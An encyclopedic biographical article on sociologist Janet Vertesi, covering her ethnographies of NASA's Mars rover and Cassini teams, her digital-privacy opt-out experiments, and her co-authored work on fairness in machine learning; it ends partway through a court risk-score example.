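# Janet Vertesi: career and work of a sociologist of science and technology

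## Training in science studies and fieldwork with the Mars rover team

Janet Vertesi is a sociologist of science and technology and an associate professor of sociology at Princeton University. She has spent much of her career inside the teams that run NASA's robotic spacecraft, observing how scientists and engineers decide what the spacecraft should do and what their data mean. Her profile at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, also lists her as a faculty affiliate of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and as editor of a book series at MIT Press.

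### Cambridge, Cornell and maps of the moon

Vertesi trained in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make scientific knowledge and technologies, and how social life shapes both and changes with them. "As a scholar, I grew up with STS," she wrote in *Seizing the Digital* (2016), an essay on how the field should treat computing. She took her first class in the history and philosophy of science in her second year as an undergraduate, then studied in Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science and Cornell's Department of Science and Technology Studies. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, lists a Cambridge MPhil and dates her time at Cornell, where she earned her doctorate, to 2008.

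In the same essay, she explains that this schooling taught her to reject technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society then adjusts. She asks whose ways of knowing a system's builders have written into it, and "whose ways of knowing are left out", rather than how digital technologies are changing social life, as a determinist would. One of her examples is Sarah Brayne's research on predictive policing in a large American city. Analysts there combined government and private data, from average incomes to licence plate readings, to map where crime would occur, and the maps led to more police in African-American and Hispanic neighbourhoods. Public officials considered the result unbiased because an algorithm had produced it, but an STS scholar would first examine the choice of data.

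In her own early research, she asked this kind of question about pictures. *Sicily or the Sea of Tranquility?* (2004) concerns two seventeenth-century astronomers, Johannes Hevelius and Giovanni Battista Riccioli, who raced to produce the ultimate guide to the moon, each with his own map and place names. The names used today come from Riccioli, a Jesuit who published them in a book he wrote to refute the Copernican system. Vertesi studied the maps themselves to find out why his names survived even though he was wrong about the universe. *Picturing the moon* (2007) treats the rivalry as a debate in images. *Mind the gap* (2008), published after she had begun her work on Mars, examines the London Underground map and how its users picture the city.

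### Early papers on people and computers

As a graduate student, Vertesi also began to publish in human-computer interaction (HCI), whose researchers study and design the ways people use computers. The CSAuthors index of computing papers lists at least 22 of her papers between 2006 and 2023. The earliest, *To have and to hold* (2006), which she wrote with Joseph Kaye and others, is about personal archives, the papers, files and emails that people keep. The academics in the study kept things to find them again, but some also wanted to leave a legacy or have something to share.

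A year later she co-wrote *How HCI interprets the probes* with Kirsten Boehner, Phoebe Sengers and Paul Dourish. Cultural probes are packets of playful tasks and materials, such as a disposable camera or a set of postcards, that designers hand out in the hope that the responses will inspire a design. The paper traces how HCI researchers had adapted the probes to very different ends. It treats this variety as a sign that the field disagreed, without quite admitting it, about what counts as a valid interpretation.

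*Postcolonial computing* (2010), written with Lilly Irani and others, applied to design the STS question of which ways of knowing are left out. Irani, Vertesi and their colleagues argued that people keep remaking culture, including through the technologies they use. They therefore rejected designers' common habit of treating culture in other parts of the world as a fixed set of national traits to which a product must adapt. They also argued that a designer who arrives with a development project brings the history of such projects and an unequal economic relation to the people it is for.

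Vertesi later cited another of Irani's projects as an example of what scholars can do with such ideas. Turkopticon, which Irani built with Six Silberman, is a browser plugin for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers can use it to report on the people who hire them and warn one another about particular jobs. It appealed to Vertesi partly for its simplicity, since a short script had done what an article could not.

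### Two years with the rover team

Vertesi describes her dissertation as "a classic laboratory ethnography". Ethnographers study a group by observing and taking part in its everyday activity over a long period. STS scholars have done this in laboratories since the 1970s, when Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar proposed that a laboratory exists to turn experimental material, such as rats, into written documents. The laboratory Vertesi studied was NASA's Mars Exploration Rover mission, which operated the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Its members, who could not physically handle what they studied, worked at several universities and at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California.

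The US National Science Foundation supported the fieldwork with a dissertation grant. According to the project abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, Vertesi planned to work with the team members at Cornell and to visit JPL and the rover laboratories, test sites and image processing centres in Arizona and Missouri. She would combine observation with interviews and archival work. She wanted to sit in on meetings where engineers and operations managers decided what the rovers were looking at and what to do next, and on discussions where scientists argued over whether an image was evidence of past water. She wanted to understand how people come to trust a digital image as objective when a camera produces it mechanically but people then manipulate it.

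Vertesi stayed with the mission for more than two years, according to *Seeing like a Rover*, her 2012 article in *Social Studies of Science*. *Pushing Pixels*, The New Inquiry's review of her later book, reports that she also served as an image calibrator, doing part of the job she was studying. In 2007, before she had finished her doctorate, a section of the American Sociological Association gave her its Hacker-Mullins prize for the best graduate student paper, according to the biography that accompanies Audrow Nash's 2020 podcast interview with her.

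Vertesi, a Canadian citizen, could not observe the engineers who were controlling the rovers, because the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's export rules for military technology, barred foreign nationals from doing so. Her direct evidence therefore covers the scientists and the meetings they shared with engineers, but not the last step, in which engineers turn a plan into commands.

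In print, Vertesi refers to team members by role or an invented first name. A reviewer in The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight, thought this let people speak more openly but kept them at a distance from the reader, and pointed out that it hardly hides the identity of the mission's principal investigator, Steven Squyres of Cornell. Vertesi knew of this difficulty, and her name is on a 2013 conference contribution about "the ethics and problems of anonymization".

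### From raw data to a drive

In *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015), the book that came out of this fieldwork, Vertesi argues that a team makes each image of Mars, and that its members work out their relationships with one another in the process. The argument is easiest to follow through a single picture. Suppose that Opportunity has stopped in front of a slope with a band of slightly paler ground across it.

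A signal between Earth and Mars can take up to twenty minutes, so the team can't steer the rover live. Instead, team members meet to plan the next day's activities, including which pictures to take. They work out how much memory is free for images and when the rover will have to stop and recharge its batteries. Each rover carries nine cameras besides its other instruments, and the plan never has room for everything the scientists want, so they have to make the case for the pictures they want.

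When the data arrive, the colours in them are not yet reliable, because changing conditions in the Martian atmosphere alter the light. The rover therefore carries a calibration target on its back, a small sundial with coloured bands at the corners, and photographs it every day. A calibrator compares the day's picture of the sundial with reference values measured on Earth and adjusts the picture of the slope accordingly. The work is routine but requires good judgement. Massimo Mazzotti's review of *Seeing Like a Rover* in *Tecnoscienza* singles out Vertesi's treatment of calibration because she shows machine procedure and human judgement as parts of one process, where earlier writers had tended to set different kinds of objectivity against each other. The rover scientists took it for granted that anyone who looks at Mars from Earth looks through software, and they did not prize the untouched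 image.

A scientist who is curious about the pale band may now raise the contrast of the corrected image or apply false colour, which marks differences in the data rather than showing what a person standing there would see. The decorrelation stretch was a popular technique on the team. The camera records the same scene through several filters, and the brightness values from those filters mostly rise and fall together. The stretch reduces this shared variation and amplifies the small differences that remain, so ground that looked uniformly reddish appears in vivid greens and purples, and the faint band on the slope might stand out sharply.

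Vertesi once asked a researcher she calls Ross, who was well known on the mission for his image stretches, to show her how he made them. He loaded some images and told her, "I just push this button." She learned more when she wanted to print one of Ross's images in an article and another scientist told her not to worry about permission, since he could make the same image on the spot and let her publish that one. Colleagues admired how Ross's pictures looked, but the pictures counted as science because others could reproduce them from the same data.

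Vertesi calls what the scientist does to the slope "drawing as". She builds the term on Ludwig Wittgenstein's "seeing as", which he explained with a figure that a viewer can see as a duck or as a rabbit, though the lines stay the same. Beyond switching between two ways of seeing, the rover scientists use their software to draw the planet "as consisting of different kinds of materials or surfaces", as Vertesi puts it in a phrase quoted by New Books Network. The drawing affects later viewings and relations in the team. One scientist might draw the slope as two minerals with a boundary between them, while a colleague working from the same data might draw it as firm ground next to loose sand. "One person's artifact," Vertesi writes, "is another's data." Neither scientist has made anything up, and the scientists insisted that they were amplifying something already in the data. But each has chosen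 which difference other people will notice.

The choice could make people uneasy. As labels and overlays accumulated on one image, a scientist snapped at a colleague to mark "what's interpreted and what's real". Nobody on the team could settle that distinction permanently, so the members had to discuss it.

Much of that talk took place in the planning meeting, where the team now looks again at the picture of the slope, this time processed. The scientists look at the pale band because they want information, while the engineers look at the angle of the ground because they want the rover to survive. Geologists with different specialities may also want different things. The members argue over the image until each of them says they are "happy" with the plan, and the rover doesn't move before then. Mazzotti concludes from Vertesi's account that an image can show something clearly, or show the team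 where to drive, only once the members have brought their interests and perceptions into line. If they agree that the band is worth a closer look and that the wheels can cope, they add the drive to the plan, and the process starts again with the rover's next pictures. Vertesi told the design magazine Disegno that a single finished panorama has thousands of additional images behind it, which team members had annotated, disputed and eventually agreed on.

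Team members did some of this reasoning with their bodies. Vertesi watched them use their feet, arms and eyes to work out how a rover might dig a trench with its wheels. Eventually she noticed the habit in herself, as "a kind of posture or stiffness" that went with Spirit's stuck wheel or Opportunity's bad shoulder joint. She first presented the observation to HCI researchers in a 2008 conference paper on embodied experience in the mission. People commonly treat machines as if they were human, and the team did too, but its members also took on characteristics of the rovers. In the 2012 article, she argued that these bodily habits help maintain social order in the group. A newcomer who has learned what the rover can see and reach can follow the discussion and make sensible proposals, and the others accept her as a competent member. In a 2019 paper for robotics researchers, Vertesi pointed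 out that much work in their field concerns one person with one robot, whereas in Mars missions, as in search and rescue, a large group decides what the robot does.

The team periodically took sweeping landscape images that members called "glory pans." These images had little scientific use and no bearing on where to drive. The team took them to keep the support of the people on whom the mission depended. Vertesi compares them with landscape painting and calls their style the Martian picturesque.

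### Reception

The book won the best book award of the American Sociological Association's section on communication, information technologies and media sociology. A reviewer in the *Times Literary Supplement* called Vertesi "Margaret Mead among the Starfleet", after the anthropologist, and her biographies have repeated the phrase since. Monica Grady, a professor of planetary and space sciences at the Open University, found the book "a most entertaining read" once she had got past the ethnographic vocabulary. William Clancey had already published a book about the same mission, *Working on Mars*, which Stephen Pyne reviewed in 2013.

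The most searching objection came from the reviewer in The New Inquiry, a researcher who studies the training of drone pilots. Vertesi had chosen to describe how the team kept producing agreement, passing over moments of rancour, and at one point she calls its social order "radical collectivity". The reviewer asked who had got into this collective and who had not, including which proposals NASA's review panel turned down and which scientists never submitted one. Vertesi could easily have raised such questions about the export rules that kept her away from the engineers. She explained that she had complied with the rules, but did not ask why a scientific mission to Mars should fall under arms control.

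Vertesi had anticipated part of this. In an endnote to the final chapter, she denies that high politics is a side issue in rover science and says she leaves it to the end "to follow my actors and the scope of my laboratory field site". The chapter deals with the outsiders to whom the team felt answerable: NASA's administrators and the members of Congress who oversee them, scientists without a place on the mission, and the general public. Mazzotti thinks the attention to routine makes the book succeed, because a group's norms are easiest to see when its members apply them every day without a crisis.

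That is a good defence of her method against the complaint about missing controversies, but not against the one about exclusion. An observer who joins a team after NASA has selected it will not meet the people the panel rejected, however long she stays. The publics in the final chapter are audiences for the mission, not failed applicants to it. The book therefore shows only how agreement worked among people already on the team.

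Vertesi had seen another difficulty before the book appeared: a study of one team could not show whether that team was unusual. The rover scientists consistently told her that their mission was harmonious and that others were hierarchical and fragmented. The abstract of a follow-up project, also on Grantome, includes the question "Is the Rover project as unique as members believe?" To answer it, she would have to spend time with another spacecraft's team.

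## Princeton sociology and the comparison of NASA teams

For the comparison, Vertesi chose the team behind Cassini, the NASA-led mission that orbited Saturn until 2017. She wrote the resulting book, *Shaping Science* (2020), at Princeton, and it is her main contribution to the sociology of organisations.

### Appointments at Princeton

After Cornell, Vertesi spent time at the University of California, Irvine, with Paul Dourish, one of her co-authors on the cultural probes paper. She then came to Princeton as a Link-Cotsen Postdoctoral Fellow in the Society of Fellows in the Liberal Arts and a lecturer in sociology. Her old homepage, *Janet Vertesi, Ph.D.*, which links to a 2011 workshop, lists both titles.

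Vertesi was an assistant professor when *Seeing Like a Rover* appeared in 2015, and still was when she spoke at the University of Washington in October 2019. She was an associate professor by November 2021, when the University of Texas announced a talk by her, and still was in November 2025, when the University of Maryland hosted her online talk about the NASA research. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy also lists her as Jacob Viner University Preceptor.

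### Two missions at the same time

As a doctoral student, Vertesi noticed that planetary scientists talked about their mission teams as if each were a living creature with its own character. A veteran of four missions said that "you change out the people and you still have the same mission personality". She began this second project before finishing the first, as she explained in Shiv Issar's *Q&A with Janet Vertesi, Author of Shaping Science* (2021), and then won grants to study another team.

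In the book she traces a mission's personality to its organisation. Her framework, which she calls "organised science", treats a scientific team as an organisation like any other, with its own structure, rituals and ways of deciding, so sociologists can study it with the tools they use on factories and firms. Her central claim is that these arrangements shape the knowledge the team produces. She adds that the effect reinforces itself, because members return to the same organisation whenever they plan or interpret an observation. After some years its habits look to them like good science, or like the nature of Mars or Saturn.

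The two missions ran at the same time, in the same field and at many of the same institutions, and some scientists worked on both. Vertesi could therefore watch the same person on two different teams. She said on Planetary Radio's *How NASA remembers—and forgets* (2025) that a scientist might behave one way in a morning meeting and quite differently in the other team's meeting that afternoon.

The missions differed in how they divided authority. Cassini, launched in 1997, was a multibillion-dollar flagship mission that involved the European Space Agency. Its several principal investigators each led a team with its own instrument. The rovers, launched in 2003, had a single principal investigator and a smaller team that shared all the instruments.

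Vertesi drew on a decade of fieldwork. She tried to move between institutions and between levels within them, whereas sociologists of organisations often enter at one level, among the executives or on the shop floor, and view the whole organisation from there. At one point she employed a team of ethnographers to watch from several positions at once. By comparing accounts, each ethnographer could see how much their own position had influenced their notes.

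In the book she disguises the missions as well as their members, calling Cassini "Helen" and the rover mission "Paris". *Nature*'s reviewer found this distracting and identified both missions immediately (*What NASA missions can teach us about teamwork*, 2020).

### How each team decided

Vertesi compares the problem both teams faced to that of 300 people on a bus with one steering wheel and one camera, who have to agree where to go and what to photograph. The spacecraft teams also had to divide power, observing time and space for data.

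Cassini's scientists worked in a matrix, in which each belonged to both an instrument team and a group concerned with a theme, such as the rings or the moons. *Nature*'s reviewer gives an example of the bargains they struck. Camera scientists want to photograph the rings at the same time as plasma scientists want to run their own instrument, which measures charged particles, and the spacecraft can't do both at once. Members of a planning group lay out the available time in a spreadsheet and colour the cells, in shades from green to pink, to see where they agree and what they still have to negotiate. The camera scientists get the time they asked for and the plasma scientists get a different slot in return, without either side having to persuade the other that its science matters more.

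Vertesi recalled in Trevor Owens's interview *How Organizations & Teams Shape Science* (2025) that she spent most of her first Saturn meeting watching people with doctorates colour in boxes. The members called this work "integration", and many of them distrusted consensus because they thought it flattened real differences of opinion. They wanted a fair division instead. "We can't make everyone happy but we can make everyone equally unhappy," says a member quoted in Vertesi's slides for the National Academies. But each planning group had its own way of working out what was fair, so when several groups had to settle something together, they started with different ideas of fairness.

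In a similar clash on Mars, one scientist might want a wide panorama and another a chemical reading from a nearby rock, when the rover has power for only one. The two can't trade slots, because no one on the team owns an instrument. Instead, members put the rover's view of the ground on a PowerPoint slide and mark it up with arrows, boxes and labels in Comic Sans, so that everyone starts from the same picture. They favour targets on which they can use several instruments, which one member called "two-for-one science". If the rock is such a target, the discussion will tend towards it. The discussion ends when each member is "happy" with the plan. The scientist who wanted the panorama would get nothing in exchange, but her colleagues would expect her to regard the plan as hers too.

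Team members liked to tell of an early meeting where someone suggested a vote. "No, we don't vote here!" the principal investigator answered, because he didn't want to create factions. Vertesi classes the team as a charismatic collective, a type that sociologists know mainly from religious and activist groups. She told Issar that fairness would have seemed a foreign idea to its members.

Such agreement can hide pressure. "This whole thing is negotiation, it helps to sound enthusiastic," one rover scientist remarked. A member who says she is happy may have been convinced, or may have decided that the observation wasn't worth the trouble of holding out. A Cassini scientist who lost an argument could at least point to the spreadsheet cell she had received in return.

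### From organisation to results

Vertesi argues that these habits shaped the data. Cassini's teams used single instruments to study the same subject for years. They learned a great deal about how the "spokes" in Saturn's rings change and how the rings' temperature varies with the seasons, but they studied the two separately. As far as she knows, few people asked whether temperature affects the spokes. Questions that needed several instruments, such as those about Titan's lakes or the hot spots on Enceladus, were hard to pursue because neither the teams nor the spacecraft suited them.

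The rover team's data showed the opposite pattern. Each instrument's coverage was full of gaps, but the scientists had used many instruments together to examine particular rocks and dunes. Digitopoly's *The Organisational Choice of PowerPoint versus Excel* (2015), a blogger's account of a talk by Vertesi, adds that scientists from different disciplines were more likely to publish together on the rover mission.

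The contrast weakened with time. Vertesi told Owens that the rover team eventually had enough observations to survey Mars with one instrument, and that scientists could combine Cassini's data sets once they were public. Each team's organisation thus affected which questions were easy to ask during the mission and which were left for later.

*The value of data* (2011), by Vertesi and Dourish, traces each team's rules on sharing data to how its members had obtained the data. A Cassini team that had bargained hard for an observation regarded the result as its own. Rover scientists had planned their observations together and saw no reason to keep the data from one another or from the public. Taxpayers paid for both missions, so public funding, the usual explanation for the rover mission's openness, doesn't account for the difference. The leader of Cassini's camera team tried to keep control of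 its images, and she and other scientists on the mission came to distrust one another. *Nature*'s reviewer adds that sexism probably played a part, citing a project scientist who said he would make her "mud-wrestle" a male colleague to settle a dispute.

Vertesi also counts scientists' careers among the results of how a team is organized. Cassini's members admired scientists who had mastered one instrument, whereas the rover team celebrated those who combined several. In a chapter on "personalities", which she calls her favourite, she describes friendship networks that went back to graduate school. Most were all-male or all-female, and nearly all were white. Some of the women's networks had more power than some of the men's, so outsiders concluded that gender no longer mattered. Yet colleagues still shut out particular women, explaining that they just didn't like them.

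Flat teams are not necessarily more inclusive. In her slides, Vertesi cites older research that women and minorities do better in hierarchies, because members of flat organisations tend to confuse merit with fitting in. She also cites an estimate that missions under one principal investigator save up to 30 percent of their costs by relying on existing relationships, which disadvantages anyone who lacks them. She thus takes up part of the question of exclusion that *Seeing Like a Rover* left open.

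### What two cases can show

The comparison establishes that the two teams worked differently and produced different kinds of data, and the fieldwork makes it plausible that the different ways of working led to the different data. Organisation is harder to establish as the cause because so much else differed. Some scientists served on both missions, which helps to rule out the idea that each had simply attracted a certain type of person. But the spacecraft, planet and budget also differed between the missions, so even these scientists experienced more than a change of organisation.

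Team members attributed the difference between the teams to their spacecraft, since one mission had a rover and the other an orbiter. This explanation has some merit. A rock stays in place, so a rover team can repeat a failed measurement, as The Space Review observed. An orbiter passes a moon at a fixed time, and scientists who know years ahead when each opportunity will come have good reason to divide them up in advance.

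The instruments mattered too, and the best example is Cassini, which Vertesi, Pappalardo and colleagues discussed in *Sociological Considerations for the Success of Planetary Exploration Missions*, a white paper for the committee setting priorities for American planetary science. When NASA chose the mission's participants in 1989, the planned spacecraft had a scan platform and turntables, which would have let the teams point their instruments largely independently. NASA cut both in a funding crisis in 1992 and fixed the instruments to the body of the spacecraft. According to the paper, team members blamed the resulting mismatch for extra cost and time in planning.

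So some of the bargaining on Cassini had a mechanical cause. But the episode also supports Vertesi's case. Once the instruments were fixed in place, the teams depended on one another much as the rover scientists did, yet they didn't become a collective. They kept their original independence and negotiated within the limits of the hardware.

Funding is the most awkward alternative explanation because Vertesi includes it in her own. She relies on "imprinting", the sociologists' term for the lasting effect of an organisation's founding conditions. Cassini inherited a multinational team from the earlier Voyager mission, and one of Cassini's leaders brought in an economist with expertise in game theory to design systems of exchange. The rover mission came out of "Faster, Better, Cheaper", NASA's drive in the 1990s for leaner missions, when flat hierarchies and charismatic founders were popular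 in nearby Silicon Valley.

The history of the two missions suggests that the comparison is not close to a natural experiment, although the Digitopoly blogger had understood from Vertesi's talk that the teams' structures came about for reasons "more random than you'd think". The money and partners that shaped each organisation also helped to determine its spacecraft and how ambitious its science could be. Some of the difference in results may have come directly from these factors, and two cases can't show how much.

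Vertesi replies that NASA has since flown orbiters with teams organised like the rover mission's, and rovers with teams more like Cassini's. She told Owens that her findings hold: "it's the organizational form that matters, not the format of the spaceship". This is the right kind of evidence against the rover-or-orbiter explanation, but she offered it in an interview, without naming the missions or comparing their data, and it doesn't address funding. She doesn't conclude that one form is better. The rover mission and Cassini both succeeded, and she advises settling the scientific goals first and then building a team to suit them.

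Scholars received the book warmly. The publisher quotes a reviewer in the *American Journal of Sociology* who called the argument "bold" and praised the "rich ethnographic detail" behind it, and one in *Metascience* who expected the book to become a blueprint for similar studies of space science. Testing the causal claim requires such studies, preferably of missions with similar budgets and different organisations.

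### Digital systems and the edited books

Vertesi thought that STS scholars had paid too little attention to tools such as spreadsheets, and she made the general case for studying them in *Seizing the Digital*. Updating Latour and Woolgar, she observed that laboratories now "turn rats into PowerPoint slides". Scientists also met by conference call, gossiped on Facebook and shared code in public repositories, so an ethnographer who stayed in one room would miss much of this activity. Vertesi wanted fieldworkers to observe a call from more than one location, and to analyse software as closely as earlier STS scholars had analysed DNA gels.

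Vertesi wrote that STS scholars were "late to this party" in studying digital systems. Researchers in media studies and HCI had already borrowed ideas from STS to study these systems, often without taking up the debates that had followed those ideas in STS. She wanted to bring that work back into STS. She acknowledged that STS scholars had written about computers since the 1980s and had produced influential studies of electronic financial markets and research databases, but she argued that they should give the same attention to digital tools wherever they encountered them in the field.

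She also asked her colleagues to look harder at their own methods. In her view, few of the social scientists and humanities scholars taking up machine learning and automated text analysis gave much thought to the assumptions about knowledge that came with the tools. As a better example, she cites "trace ethnography", which Stuart Geiger and David Ribes developed to study Wikipedia. They used the site's logs and usernames to reconstruct what its editors, vandals and automated programs had done, but questioned how complete these records were.

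Vertesi also pursued these aims as an editor. With Catelijne Coopmans, Michael Lynch and Steve Woolgar, she edited *Representation in Scientific Practice Revisited* (2014), which revisits how scientists make and use images, the subject of a 1990 collection by Lynch and Woolgar. Lynch had been one of her teachers. In her essay, Vertesi lists the 2014 volume among works that reopen an old STS question through digital images.

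*digitalSTS* (2019), which she edited with Ribes and others, grew out of conversations that began in 2011 among scholars who shared her interest in digital systems. Her own chapter is about PowerPoint and Excel. In 2017, she, Ribes, Laura Forlano, Yanni Loukissas and Marisa Cohn wrote *Engaging, Designing, and Making Digital Systems* for the fourth edition of the *Handbook of Science and Technology Studies*. Its inclusion suggests that others in the field were taking the argument seriously, although several of its authors had been making that argument from the start.

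By then, STS scholars were familiar with the "Systems" in that chapter's title, but less so with the "Making". Those who wanted to change something had usually written policy recommendations or worked with activists. In *Seizing the Digital*, Vertesi urged them to design and build alternatives as well, to show people that a technology could have been based on different assumptions.

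## CITP, data privacy and fairness in machine learning

Vertesi had been living without Google for four years when she urged her colleagues to build alternatives. She gave it up partly because of what she had learned from computer scientists at Princeton. People there with technical and social interests in such questions meet at the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

### The centre and its courses

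Princeton's engineering school and its School of Public and International Affairs jointly run CITP, according to Princeton Engineering's *Center for Information Technology Policy*. CITP's researchers come from engineering, public policy and the social sciences. Vertesi wrote columns for TIME between May 2014 and May 2015, and her author page there lists her as a faculty fellow of the centre, so the affiliation probably dates from those years or earlier.

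According to her CITP profile, Vertesi runs Tech/Soc, an interdisciplinary reading group on technology and society. Others have since taken over, including Mako Hill, who led the group in 2023–24 and asked members to take turns choosing something to read or watch, according to Princeton CITP's *CITP Reading Group*.

Her teaching on the sociology of technology also counted towards the centre's certificate in technology and society. Princeton University's *Class*, a news item from the course's first year, describes a room without laptops or phones, except in one session when students tried the virtual world Second Life to find out how awkward a virtual body feels. Certificate students also complete a research project, and Princeton CITP warns them that good intentions alone don't qualify a project, because nearly all engineering aims at a better society. Princeton now has a Minor in Technology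 and Society, and Princeton Keller Center's *Technology and Society Courses* lists "Sociology of Technology". More recently, students from one of Vertesi's design classes tested a card game about data privacy at CITP.

Biographies of Vertesi differ on her advisory work. EPIC describes her as a former member of the advisory board of Data & Society, a research institute in New York, so any biography that lists the post as current is out of date. EPIC's profile does not name a role for her with the organization.

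### Leaving Google

In January 2012, Google announced that it would merge its separate privacy policies into one document on 1 March. In *Changing our privacy policies, not our privacy controls*, Google's public policy director, Chavez (2012), presented this as the kind of simplification that lawmakers and regulators had requested. Vertesi cared about the data. Boulton (2012), in *Google Privacy Policies Rile Users, Regulators With Zero Opt-Out*, quotes a Google director explaining that the company might combine the information signed-in users gave its various services: "we'll treat you as a single user across all our products".

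Vertesi had two objections. First, people behave differently in different settings, and she had assumed that her activity on YouTube would stay there. Second, she knew from the work of Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, that someone who combines a few anonymised data sets can often identify an individual. She found no way to refuse the change and keep her account, so she left. After she deleted all her mail, Google showed her a sad face and a message that its servers were "feeling unloved". She calls such messages "dark patterns", designs that push users towards the choice that suits the company.

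### Hiding a pregnancy from advertisers

In her next, harder experiment, which she described in 2014, Vertesi tried to keep marketing companies from finding out about her pregnancy for all nine months. Expectant parents make many large purchases and form habits that last for years, so advertisers pay well to identify them. Vertesi (2014), in *My Experiment Opting Out of Big Data*, cites a report that identifying one pregnant woman is worth as much to marketers as basic personal details about as many as 200 people. ThinkProgress' *Meet The Woman Who Did Everything In Her Power* puts the value of a pregnant woman's data at 15 times that of an average person's.

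Vertesi and her husband phoned friends and relatives with the news of her pregnancy and asked them to keep it off the internet. She visited baby-related sites only through Tor, a browser that sends traffic through a series of computers to hide who is visiting. In shops she paid cash and refused loyalty cards. For online purchases she opened an Amazon account under an email address on a private server, paid with gift cards she had bought with cash, and had the goods sent to a locker.

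Two of her decisions turned this from a precaution into an experiment. She kept her Facebook and Twitter accounts because she thought she would learn less by closing them. She also did not use an ad blocker, so that she could judge what companies had worked out about her from the advertisements in her ordinary browser.

The people around her were harder to control than the websites. Two relatives mentioned the pregnancy in private Facebook messages, believing that this didn't count as putting it on Facebook. They were thinking about who else could read the messages, while Vertesi was thinking about what the company's servers would record. In a TIME column that September about stolen celebrity photographs, she argued more generally that the data people store online is interpersonal, although they think of it as personal.

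The precautions also began to look suspicious. When her husband went to a local shop to buy enough gift cards for a pushchair, he saw a notice that the shop could limit such purchases and had to report excessive ones to the authorities. The couple's frequent cash withdrawals and daily use of Tor looked suspicious too. No investigator contacted them, so the experiment showed only how a system built to detect crime might classify their behaviour. But it was good evidence against the standard reply to complaints about data collection, that anyone who dislikes a service can simply leave, because Vertesi could not do so without losing money and offending relatives.

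### What a breach reveals

In 2014, Vertesi called her method "infrastructural inversion", which means making visible a system that people rely on without noticing. In *The Mars Rover Isn't Stealing Our Data, with Janet Vertesi*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, she used another sociological term, the "breaching experiment", in which a researcher deliberately breaks a rule that everyone else follows and watches what happens. Her example is a chess player who makes an illegal move with a rook to take the opponent's queen. The opponent's annoyance makes the rule visible, and the same method works on unwritten social rules.

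At an early meeting about digital humanities at Princeton, a colleague asked whether Vertesi was still doing her "no Google thing" and whether she was going to make it hard to share documents. Using Google was officially optional, but his irritation suggests that it had become part of being a cooperative colleague. Others were glad to help, and some offered to email her files every week so that she wouldn't have to open a Google site.

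When Vertesi ran her own mail server, the large email providers treated the messages she sent as spam. In principle, anyone can run a mail server and exchange messages with everyone else, but a few companies now decide whether those messages arrive. She blames the companies' consolidation and the rules they set to suit themselves. Her experience supports the claim about consolidation better than the claim about self-serving rules, since a provider could adopt the same filters simply to stop real spam.

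The experiments are limited as measurements because one household can't show how often such things happen, and a company may guess that a customer is pregnant without showing her an advertisement for nappies. The experiments are more useful for finding mechanisms that an ordinary user would miss, such as the spam filters or a relative's private message.

### Who can afford to opt out

Vertesi acknowledged from the start that most people lack the time, money and technical skill for any of this. She told Marketplace (2014) that she wouldn't recommend the experiment to others, and ThinkProgress that she didn't think it was feasible for everyone. She advised people instead to think about which services they wanted to use and what information to give them. Nine years later she was still turning down discounts at the till and buying components for projects that might fail. She said on the podcast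 that "not everybody can live like this" and called it "a privilege."

For one of those projects, she tried to build a mobile phone from a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) and parts she soldered at her kitchen table. It worked, but not very well, and she concluded that a full smartphone takes hundreds of people to build, much like a Mars rover. She now uses phones that run Sailfish, a Linux-based operating system from a company that former Nokia engineers founded.

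In October 2022, Vertesi launched the Opt Out Project website, which offers alternatives to Google and a series of posts on how to keep a pregnancy private. That June, the US Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion, and women had begun to worry about what their period-tracking apps recorded. Around 2013, Vertesi had argued on a conference panel that people who share sensitive information safely today assume they will always have the rights that make it safe.

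According to the Opt Out Project, she announced the Cybercleanse, a 21-day course in reducing one's digital footprint, on 1 January 2025. Tech Reclaimers, a non-profit that offers workshops and peer support, followed that July. Its first initiative asked people to stay off their favourite social app for one day a month, as she describes in the Opt Out Project's *Stop the Scroll! And other Opt Out News* (2025). She suggested that they could spread out the 21 days of the Cybercleanse in the same way.

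The next spring, Vertesi wrote in the Opt Out Project's *Reclaimers, Techtonic, Space and more* (2026) that "opting out is hard to do alone." By then the group had a forum and chat channels where members could ask for help. The Opt Out Project's *The Cybercleanse, redux, videos and tips* (2026) reports that in April members were working through the course a week at a time and planning to leave services one by one. They could follow the course on Instagram, so they didn't have to quit Meta's platforms before starting.

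This only partly answers the objection. Other members can save a newcomer time and help her with technical skills, but they can't restore her loyalty-card discount or get her mail past a large provider's filter. In a 2015 column, Vertesi argued that California should stop counting on individuals to solve its water crisis, because even 50,000 shorter showers would make little difference. The same reasoning applies to privacy. In 2014 she called for companies to find other ways of making money online and for society to treat the privacy of personal information as a basic human right. Tech Reclaimers can't achieve either by helping people one at a time.

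### Fairness and the five traps

Vertesi wrote *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) with Andrew Selbst and danah boyd, both of Data & Society, and the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. The paper is for computer scientists who try to make machine learning fair. Its main example is software that courts use to score defendants, who can't opt out.

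In computer science, abstraction means describing a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, while ignoring how it works inside and where the inputs came from. Programmers depend on it. Fairness researchers had used it to treat fairness as a property of a model, choosing a mathematical definition and then adjusting the model or its training data until the outputs satisfied it. Selbst and colleagues call this a category error, because fairness belongs to a social or legal system, such as a court, and the model is only one part of that system. They were partly criticising their own work, since Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had co-written one of the papers they discuss.

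They describe five traps that follow from the error. A county court might buy a tool to predict which defendants will miss their hearings. A judge would see each defendant's score and decide whether to release the person, set bail or order detention.

The designers have promised that the tool will treat Black and white defendants alike, and it recommends release for 70 of every 100 in each group. The judge follows every recommendation for white defendants but detains 20 of the 70 Black defendants whom the tool would release. As a result, 70 white defendants go home but only 50 Black defendants do, even though the tool's recommendations were equal. The designers have fallen into the framing trap because they promised fairness in a process that includes the judge but modelled only the tool.

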